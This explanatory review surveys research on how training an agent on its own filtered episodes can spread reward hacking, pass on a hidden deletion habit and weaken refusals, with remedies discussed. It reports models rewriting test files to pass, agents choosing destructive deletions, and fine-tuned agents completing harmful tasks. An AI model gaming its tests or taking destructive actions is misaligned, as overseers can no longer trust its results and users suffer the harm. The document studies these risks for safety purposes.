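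Such a small share of hacks can matter because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model tries. After fine-tuning, the model occasionally rewrites the test and earns full reward each time. The examples also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a particular way to cheat. It cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test file, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach.

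Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, and the smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20% at 1.2% contamination. Khalifa and colleagues then built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment with 10% hacked examples. The fine-tuned model showed little hacking, but after reinforcement learning on the flawed test the rate exceeded 96%. A developer who tested the model after fine-tuning but not after reinforcement learning would have missed the danger. A KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model did not help, perhaps because it was too small compared with the reward. If the starting model hacks once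 in a hundred attempts, a version that always hacks in the same ways has a KL divergence from it of only log 100, or about 4.6. At the largest weight tried, 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward for a pass is 1.

Damani and colleagues had more success with a classifier that learned to distinguish the model's answers from the examples. They multiplied the reward by the classifier's score, and hacking fell to 1%. Nine in ten of the examples were honest, so once hacking became common in the model's answers, the classifier could use it to identify them.

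The same selection happens more slowly in the shop's monthly rounds. By the selection formula, if a trick appears in 1% of episodes and always passes the filter, while other episodes pass 72.5% of the time, it would take 15 rounds for the trick to appear in most episodes. The shop's contamination is probably above 1.2%, because a customer's silence is a much looser check than a program's test.

Countdown-Code also provides the best evidence that complete filtering can work. Khalifa and colleagues used the exact arithmetic check to remove every hack before fine-tuning, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the loophole still open. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. This is compatible with the GPT-4o-mini result, because o4-mini wrote its solutions under a prompt that did not encourage cheating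 and the smaller models trained with the same prompt, so no encouragement to cheat was removed before training.

### A deletion habit passed on through harmless tasks

The next experiment filtered the bad behaviour out of the data and also used tasks that gave no reason for it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studied distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something, such as an account that posts spam. It then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs like reading files and compiling reports. A filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "remove", "wipe" and "clean". The student, a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the remaining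 plans.

The researchers then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could delete, archive or flag for review. In this test the student only stated a plan. In a further test, it had up to eight turns to make tool calls that took effect in a simulated system, and it could look things up freely before acting.

Two control students help separate the deletion habit from the general effects of distillation. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher whose 150 training examples matched the deletion teacher's, except that each used a reversible tool instead of a destructive one.

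| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, tools run | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The plan-only figures overstate the transfer. Even a student of the random-task teacher chose a destructive action 16.4% of the time, probably because all the teachers wrote short plans that immediately committed to one action, which was sometimes destructive. When the agents could investigate first, this general effect almost disappeared. But the student of the deletion teacher still chose a destructive action first 20 percentage points more often than the student of the reversible-action teacher, so the deletion habit had transferred.

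The students' behaviour changed on tasks where the instructions left the choice open, which are also the tasks a team is least likely to have written a test for. When the prompt forbade destruction, the students nearly always obeyed, with destruction rates of 0–3% in almost every condition. Their scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests stayed close to the original model's.

#### How one run differed from another

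The 35.5% is an average over three training runs that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The three runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so a developer who trained only once might have seen a serious problem or a modest one.

Dang and colleagues also had a second language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. In a small trial, this auditor had caught all five destructive plans and passed all three harmless ones. In the training data it found a single offending plan, which called a tool for purging records and had slipped past the keyword filter. Removing it did not reduce the transfer. The student with the lowest rate went from 8.8% to 27.8%, and the average rose to 41.8%. Removing a plan that the filter was meant to catch is very unlikely to have taught the student to delete more, so the jump suggests that a tiny change in the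 data can shift the outcome of a run by as much as a different seed does.

#### The filter as a source of information

The filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans in the three runs, and at least 397 for each of the two control teachers. If the three counts follow the order in which the paper lists the runs, the more plans a run lost, the more destructive its student was.

A filter can create a signal in the following way. Suppose the harmless tasks consist of 200 reports and 200 account reviews, and the teacher mentions deletion in 10% of its plans for reports and 80% of its plans for reviews. The filter leaves 180 reports and 40 reviews. Every remaining plan is clean, but account reviews have dropped from half of the data to 18%. In general, if *d(x)* is the chance that the teacher's plan for task *x* trips the filter, the task's share of the kept data is

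$$q(x) = \frac{1-d(x)}{\sum_{x'} \big(1-d(x')\big)}$$

The shares therefore show where the teacher tended to delete. An auditor who reads one plan at a time cannot see this, but comparing the kept tasks with the original list would show it immediately. This comparison belongs in a developer's data audits before training.

It is less clear that the students learned from this signal. A shortage of account reviews has no obvious connection to a habit of deleting accounts. Across ten conditions, students tended to be more biased when the filter kept less, but this could be chance (p = 0.109), or it could arise because teachers with a stronger bias also lose more plans to the filter. With larger models from the Qwen family, the filter kept most of the data and the students still picked up the habit. They made destructive first choices in 33.1% of cases at 14 billion parameters and 22.8% at 32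 billion, against 3.8% and 6.6% for the original models.

Plan length and tool choice don't explain the habit's transfer either. The deletion teacher's plans were 9 to 14 words long, against about 65 for the original model's, but the control teachers wrote equally short plans and passed on no such habit. On the tasks that both sets covered, the deletion teacher's surviving plans used milder tools than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit. They suggest that it may not be in the text at all, because training on a teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share habits.

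### The dispute over subliminal learning

That suggestion comes from earlier work on simpler traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a teacher model that preferred owls to write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, could also pass through data that looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nature Asia's summary noted that the mechanism was still unclear and that the traits were simple ones, such as a favourite animal or tree.

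Dang and colleagues saw a rise from 16.2% to 25.5% when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, but this doesn't refute the shared-base condition. Their control students were all Llama models, and distillation alone raised the plan-only figure by 15 points in those students. The smaller rise in Qwen may therefore have nothing to do with deletion.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. The researchers varied the rank, and so the size, of the LoRA adapter. With a teacher told to love wolves, the student named wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. For other animals, the rate peaked at other ranks. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

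The prompt mattered just as much. The 50% figure came from a student that had the same system prompt in training and in the test. The figure fell to 20% with a different prompt in the test and to 13% with no prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect disappeared. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of particular settings.

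This offers developers only limited reassurance, because many fine-tune with LoRA and most use the same system prompt in training and in production, and Nief and colleagues found the effect under those conditions. With a matching prompt that named ChatGPT, their student mentioned wolves in 98% of answers at rank 8. They also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public and where Cloud and colleagues had found their most consistent effects. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, at rank 16 in the main experiments, so their work doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have prevented the deletion habit.

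The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues counted answers that contained the animal's name and found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, October 2026) measured changes in the probability of each possible answer, which can detect shifts too small to change what the model writes. It tested 30 traits at a time in five open models, including Llama 3.1. In all 30 test conditions, a teacher's preference spilled over more to related traits than to unrelated ones.

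Students often gained more of a related trait than of the teacher's own. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's in 75.3% of 900 comparisons, and a trait from the same family did in 56.4%. In one run with a teacher that favoured vermilion, the student ended up about 50,000 times more likely than a control student to answer "red", but its probability of answering "vermilion" had barely changed, so a test for the teacher's exact preference would have found almost nothing.

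Nobody has shown yet that agents' habits behave like colours, but if they do, a developer who worries about deletion should also test for overwriting files or revoking access. Zhao and Zhong also used LoRA, at rank 8, and gave teacher and student the same starting weights, so their results don't answer the objection that the effect depends on LoRA.

### When the agent is its own teacher

In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a bias that the student lacked. They aimed for a teacher that chose deletion on at least 80% of the tasks that called for it, and the owl teacher had an instruction to love owls. In the shop's loop, October's agent trains on episodes it wrote itself. Teacher and student therefore share every weight, as subliminal learning seems to require, but the teacher also has no trait that the student lacks.

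The mathematics of the first training step makes this exact. When a model trains on its own unfiltered output, the average push on its weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Any bias the agent already has stays about where it was. A finite log is never perfectly balanced, so repeated passes over it will still move the model somewhat, but in no consistent direction.

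A lasting change occurs only if something upsets this balance. The filter is designed to upset it by dropping some of the output. Removing the prompt also upsets it, because the episodes were generated with the instructions in context but the model is trained without them. The balance also fails when the episodes come from a different version of the agent, which happens whenever a new version is released before the labels for the old one's episodes arrive, as with the refund shop's late October tickets.

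Loops that restart from the original model each round, as STaR and CUA-Master do, slow drift, but by design they also recreate the arrangement in the distillation experiments. Suppose November's agent has begun to give refunds immediately. The shop removes every episode in which it did so and trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. November's agent is now the teacher, and the fresh copy is a student that has the same base but not the habit.

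An ordinary habit would probably be weaker than a planted one, and a weak habit may not get through the filter. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to delete only when a trigger phrase appeared, which made it destructive on half of its training examples. Its three students differed from the original model by −1.0 to +0.2 percentage points. The researchers could not tell whether the habit failed to pass to the students because it was weaker or because it depended on the phrase.

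## How training on harmless tasks weakens refusals

Suppose someone asks the refund agent for the delivery address on a former partner's order. The agent should decline, and before any training on its own episodes it probably does. The kept episodes contain almost no such requests, because they are rare and the seven-day rule tends to drop the episodes in which the agent correctly declines. After fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary refunds, the next version may give out the address, even though the agent never did so in any training episode.

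Researchers first saw this effect in chat models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that further training on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less than training on harmful data did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the harmless-data experiment on three more recent models, one Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5, and all three gave substantially more harmful answers afterwards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals weakened similarly after training on mathematics problems.

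### The opening words

The first few words of a language model's response usually determine whether it will help. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful tasks, all of its refusals on web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on coding tasks began with "I can't". The web figure is partly circular, because the test software detected refusals by opening phrases like these. In training episodes, by contrast, a web agent typically starts by naming a button or link and then clicks it, while a coding agent explains its next step and runs some code.

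Fine-tuning makes those openings more probable, which leaves less probability for every other opening. Let *r* be the probability that the model opens with a refusal and *a* the probability that it opens with an action. If training lowers the log-odds of refusing by δ on anything that looks like an agent task, then

$$\frac{r'}{a'} = e^{-\delta}\,\frac{r}{a}$$

With δ = 1, the chance of refusing an ordinary refund ticket falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, which nobody would notice. But if the old version refused the address request 60% of the time and otherwise carried it out, the new version refuses it only 36% of the time. If the developer makes the model always pick its most probable next token, as Hahm and colleagues did in their tests, the agent switches from always refusing this request to always carrying it out.

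A real shift would vary across prompts. But harmful requests reach the agent with the same instructions, tools and output format as ordinary ones, and the training data has no harmful requests that would counteract it.

The fine-tuned model may still detect harmful requests but no longer use that information to refuse them. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. Positive scores indicate harm. In the fine-tuned Llama agent, the probe's average score was 6.14 over the words of a harmful task, but −4.87 at the last position before the reply. When the researchers pushed the model's activity in the probe's "harmful" direction, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 6% to 96%, but the agent also refused 98% of harmless tasks. These results are consistent with the explanation above,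 though the researchers trained the probe on chat requests and on averages over whole inputs, so its score at one position in a web task is less reliable.

An agent that trains on its own episodes should be under less of this pressure. It already opens ordinary tickets with an action 99% of the time, so those openings add almost nothing to the loss. The pressure comes mainly from tickets where the agent might have declined, because the filter tends to keep the episodes in which it went ahead. Hahm and colleagues used existing collections of web and coding episodes instead of the models' own, so one round of training at the shop would probably weaken refusals less than their experiments did.

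### Results for web and coding agents

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmless web tasks and, separately, on harmless coding tasks. They also fine-tuned two commercial models on the coding tasks. They tested each version on both ordinary and harmful tasks. The 63 harmful web tasks took place on mock websites and included buying illegal goods, posting abuse and uploading private medical files. The 2,085 harmful coding tasks included deleting critical system files. Each table cell gives the figures before and after fine-tuning.

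| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, coding | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
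| GLM-4-9B-Chat, coding | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, coding | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Harmful completions rose in all eight rows, and refusals fell in six. The refusal rate of Gemini-2.0-flash, which outside developers can fine-tune only through Google's service, fell from 19.9% to 3.2%.

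The web agents had low refusal rates even before training, possibly in part because their prompt included the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand". The prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change in refusals, but both rates might have been higher without that line.

### Less refusal or more skill

An agent that can't find its way around a website can't complete harmful tasks there either, so a rise in harmful completions may just mean that the agent has become more competent. The two effects combine as

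$$h = (1 - r)\,c$$

where *h* is the harmful completion rate, *r* now stands for the refusal rate and *c* is the share of unrefused tasks that the agent completes.

Before training, Llama refused 20 of the 63 harmful web tasks and completed 15, or 35% of those it did not refuse. Afterwards it refused 5 and completed 39, or 67% of those it did not refuse. Harmful completions therefore rose from 24% to 62% of all tasks. If the tasks it used to refuse were about as hard as the others, completions would have risen to about 32% had only its refusals changed, and to about 46% had only its skill changed. On that assumption, Llama's gain in skill explains more of the rise than its lost refusals do.

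On web tasks, Qwen's harmful completions rose from 9 to 36 after training. Its refusals also rose, from 2 to 8, so lost refusals explain none of the increase. The number of tasks it neither refused nor completed fell from 52 to 19. Most of the additional harmful completions were therefore on tasks that Qwen had previously tried and failed, or had avoided in words that the software did not count as a refusal.

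Success on ordinary web tasks is a poor measure of how much skill contributed to the increase in completed harmful tasks. Qwen's success rate on ordinary tasks rose only from 3.0% to 7.3%, but those tasks were long, and no harmful task needed more than four steps. The harmful tasks had harmless counterparts, such as buying legal goods on the same site. On a subset of both, the fine-tuned agents completed 69% to 76% of the harmless tasks and 53% to 63% of the harmful ones. The same comparison for the original models would show how much of the increase came from skill.

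The coding results are better evidence that refusals themselves weaken, because all five models refused less often and the test was much larger. Llama seems to be the clearest case, since its harmful completions rose by 23 points while its success on ordinary tasks did not change. However, another table in the same paper lists the fine-tuned agent's ordinary coding success as 84.3%, not 71.8%, and the ordinary tasks were household puzzles that require different skills from the harmful ones.

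A developer therefore needs both the harmful completion rate and the refusal rate. If the refund agent tries to find the former partner's order and fails, no address leaks and the harmful completion rate stays low, but the agent was willing to help and a more skilled version will succeed. The refusal rate can also mislead, because an agent may object and then comply, or decline in words that the software doesn't recognise. Results on matched harmless tasks show whether a change in either rate reflects a change in skill. The regression suite should keep all three results in separate slices.

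### When models generate their own training tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four models before and after they improved by training on tasks of their own making. In the training method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and solves them, and a Python program checks the answers and supplies the reward. The table gives the share of answers judged safe on HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, which are sets of harmful requests, and the refusal rate on RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious software.

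| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

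To see when refusals weakened, Shao and colleagues trained the two 7-billion-parameter models themselves and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps for 200 steps. The smoothed curves declined gradually, and no single step accounted for the drop.

A second method, AgentGen, trains models on planning tasks in computer-generated environments. After this training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also behaved less safely on a benchmark of 2,000 agent test cases. The third system, SEAgent, operates a computer and generates harder tasks for itself as it improves. Its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites.

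SEAgent also became much more capable. Its success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8%, so part of the rise in unsafe completions could again come from greater skill. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also found unsafe *intentions* more often in most categories of risk, and that measure does not require the agent to succeed. When one user asked for a horrific picture in a normal video to frighten viewers, the trained agent opened an image editor and typed the caption. Shao and colleagues write that the original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing links, and that training removed both habits.

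Another weakness of the Absolute-Zero results is that some of the starting models were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in refusing. A base model's answer may be scored as safe only because it rambles, so self-training could raise the model's harm score simply by making it more coherent.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from models that had been through safety training. After 500 steps of self-training on mathematics, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 98.7% to 75.4% in Gemma-2-2B-IT and from 96.2% to 72.1% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. Refusal rates in the same models also fell under Absolute-Zero. These are small models answering chat requests, but the result rules out a lack of initial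 safety training as the general explanation.

#### Fine-tuning on successes did more damage

In another test, directly relevant to curation, Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions from an Absolute-Zero run and found nothing harmful. They then used every correctly solved problem for supervised fine-tuning of the original Qwen2.5-7B Coder, which is close to what the refund shop does. The model's share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning.

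They suspect that the optimisation pressure is the cause. The data's origin may also have contributed, because later versions of the model wrote many of the solutions, which made them off-policy for the original. One run on one model can't separate these explanations, but it does show that fine-tuning on verified, correct and harmless solutions can reduce safety more than the reinforcement learning that produced them.

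#### Effects beyond refusals

Training on harmless episodes can change how an agent behaves even when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmless tool-use episodes, then tested it in a scenario where it could leak information in pursuit of a goal. The model leaked in 15.5% of runs, up from 4.6% before training. Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned ones showed any scheming in separate tests, so the change appears to be narrow. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that stored notes can also bias an agent towards acting, without any change to its weights.

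### Evidence that safety training can last

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) did not find the same loss, although Plaut had expected to. Most of the requests he studied were legitimate but needed care, such as a request to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without specifying the new dose. A safe agent checks the records and asks what the dose should be, but one of his untrained agents guessed a dose and entered it.

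All 19 open models he tested showed this tendency to act at the first opportunity, so they had little safety for further training to weaken. He therefore trained four of them to act safely and then trained them again for helpfulness. After the second stage, they kept on average 84% of their safety gain over models trained only for helpfulness. When he reversed the order, the models kept hardly any of their gain in helpfulness.

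Plaut used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse episodes, whereas the shop's filter supplies only the better ones. He also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was weak. Still, the original developers' safety training had barely affected how these models used tools, while the effects of safety training on tool use itself lasted. Refusals might therefore survive longer in an agent whose safety training used its own tools and tasks, though nobody has tested this for the supervised fine-tuning that the shop uses.

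### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to supply the agent's opening words without changing the fine-tuned weights. Hahm and colleagues began every reply from the Llama agent with "I can't", and the share of harmful web tasks it completed fell from 76.2% to zero. That baseline is higher than the 61.9% in their main results, and they do not explain the difference. The recorded refusal rate rose from zero to 100%, but a reply that starts with "I can't" counts as a refusal almost by definition. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in coding, and the agent still completed 48.1% of harmful coding tasks.

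A more carefully chosen opening did much better. In a method called PING, GPT-4o proposes openings, the developer tests them on a handful of harmful and harmless tasks, and the best ones guide the next batch. The openings selected this way are general statements that the agent helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones. On average, they raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 1.8 points in each.

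The search rewarded any reply with a recognised refusal phrase, and the evaluation counted refusals the same way, so part of the gain could be a change of wording. The rate of completed harmful tasks is an independent check, and it fell to 9.5% for the Llama web agent. The position of the text also mattered, as that agent completed 58.7% of harmful tasks when similar text came at the end of the user's message. PING is weaker in coding, where Llama refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks. It can be combined with a separate classifier that screens requests. Adding one called WildGuard raised Gemini-2.0-flash's refusal rate from 69.5% to 80.8% with no further loss of success on ordinary tasks.

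A developer who wants the weights themselves to retain refusals can add refusals to the training data. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agent requests with multi-step episodes of harmless tasks. It also describes a related method that trains agents to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. The refund shop could run its old version on harmful requests, keep the correct refusals and add them to the month's data. It would also need similar-looking legitimate requests, such as a customer asking for the address on their own order, or the new version might learn to refuse anything that mentions an address.

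Adding safety data has a mixed record. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues described earlier, it did little to stop manipulation even when it made up 75% of the data. Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety after self-training, using 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The 7-billion-parameter base model's share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. The gain of 13 safe answers out of 400 could easily be chance. Plaut trained on safety and helpfulness together, but this only moved his models along the same trade-off between the two, even though his data contained episodes that scored well on both.

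Methods from 2026 are designed to avoid that trade-off. Yin, Li and Wang (2026) present FATE in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*. FATE turns the agent's own failures, which the shop's filter throws away, into corrected examples, and selects among them for both safety and usefulness, including whether the agent refuses too much. They report 82.6% less compliance with harmful requests than strong alternatives, with useful behaviour preserved. A developer using FATE must find the failures and produce reliable corrections, which is much more work than deleting bad episodes. *SafeEvolve* (2026) also uses the agent's completed episodes, but updates both the model's weights and the software around it.

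Other methods protect the parts of the model that produce refusals. RefusalGuard preserves the internal structure associated with refusing. In training on mathematics, it preserved more of the model's safety than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive accuracy. The study that repeated Qi and colleagues' experiment pruned each model before fine-tuning. After training on harmless data, the pruned Llama model scored 0.036 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.300 for the unpruned one. The benefit was smaller in the largest model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 0.153 with pruning and 0.224 without.

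Liu and colleagues found a set of internal features, fewer than 2% of the total, that strongly affect refusals. Switching them off in a Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing a random set of the same size had no consistent effect. When they penalised training steps that altered these features, refusal rates stayed above 95% throughout self-training, and the models improved as much at mathematics as they did without the penalty.

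The method needs a tool trained to read the particular model's features, and such tools exist for only some open models. Developers also have to tune the penalty, because a heavy one makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Liu and colleagues report keeping such refusals below 18%, but a rate near that would be far too high for a refund desk. The paper gives the weight of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In its test on Llama, a weight of 0.5 brought refusals of harmful requests to only about 90%, so a developer who copied the lower setting might get much less protection.

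## What builds up over repeated rounds

When Shao and colleagues trained models on tasks the models had generated themselves, safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. The refund shop adds more steps every month, so changes too small to notice in one round can add up. The agent can lose skills that don't appear in its logs, or settle on fewer ways of solving a problem. A habit can also spread from one setting to others where nobody rewarded it.

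### Why one task overwrites another

Suppose the refund agent also answers warranty questions, but the shop trains only on refund episodes. Both skills depend on the same weights. When training takes a small step of size η to reduce the loss on refunds, the loss on warranty questions changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{warranty}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{refund}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{warranty}}$$

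If the two gradients point in similar directions, the agent gets better at both tasks. If they conflict, warranty answers get worse, and training doesn't correct this because the loss is computed only on refunds. Researchers call a severe decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Transformer reports that they first saw it in toy networks over 35 years ago, and that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones.

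No developer can test every skill a language model has, so it would help to have a warning sign that needs only data from the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared many candidates. The best was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, averaged over inputs *x* from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

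Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original model and *p* is the fine-tuned one. *D* is large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives responses that the original often gave.

They first tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as right for a picture of an even one, so it could reach a perfect score in many ways. Some runs used reinforcement learning and others supervised fine-tuning on different sets of right answers. In every case the loss of skill on clothes followed the same curve when plotted against *D*. The other measures did worse:

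| Measure of how much the network changed | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence *D* | 96% |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 93% |
| Total variation between the outputs | 80% |
| Change in internal activity (two measures) | 52–55% |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 34–58% |

The language-model experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Six general tests, in areas such as common sense and programming, measured what it forgot. *D* explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the general scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on outside answers also improved the new skill but lowered the general scores, most of all when the new skill was mathematics.

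Staying close to the original network's behaviour seems to protect old skills, rather than the training method itself. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers were closest to the original network's behaviour and trained a network on them with supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

### Fresh episodes and stale ones

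Reinforcement learning trains on new answers drawn from the current model and makes the wrong ones less likely. Either feature could explain why it causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested them separately. One method drew fresh answers from the current model, gave right ones a weight of one and ignored wrong ones. It caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Another method made wrong answers less likely but took all its examples from outside the model, and it caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from on-policy data, meaning answers drawn from the current model. This is encouraging for the shop, because its filter also keeps the agent's own successes and ignores the rest.

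A filter should change a model only gently because, of all the ways of behaving that always pass, the closest to the original model is the original model restricted to the episodes that pass. Its distance from the original, now measured in the reverse direction, is −log of the pass rate. If 72.5% of episodes always passed and the rest never did, a perfectly fitted model would move by 0.32 in the first round and then stop, because all its episodes would pass.

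The refund shop's filter depends partly on luck, so it has no such stopping point. In the earlier example, where the agent either checks the policy or refunds at once, the first round shifts that choice by a KL divergence of only 0.005. The formula for repeated selection gives a divergence of about 1.04 after ten rounds.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a more immediate problem with filtered data. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The table compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model. A negative loss means the other scores rose slightly.

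| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain on task | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
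| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

They also tried the shop's approach. The starting model answered the questions, a checker kept the correct answers, and the model trained on that fixed set for two passes. It still forgot far more than a model trained with reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. But when the model wrote a new set of answers before each pass, it forgot little or nothing and did about as well or better on the target task.

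This probably happens because repeated training on a few thousand answers keeps making those particular answers more likely, even though they came from the model itself. The argument that filtering changes a model only slightly doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a model that matches the filtered distribution. After the first steps, the data no longer represents what the current model would write. Chen and colleagues could reduce forgetting by cutting the learning rate to a tenth, but the model then fell short on the target task, even after ten passes.

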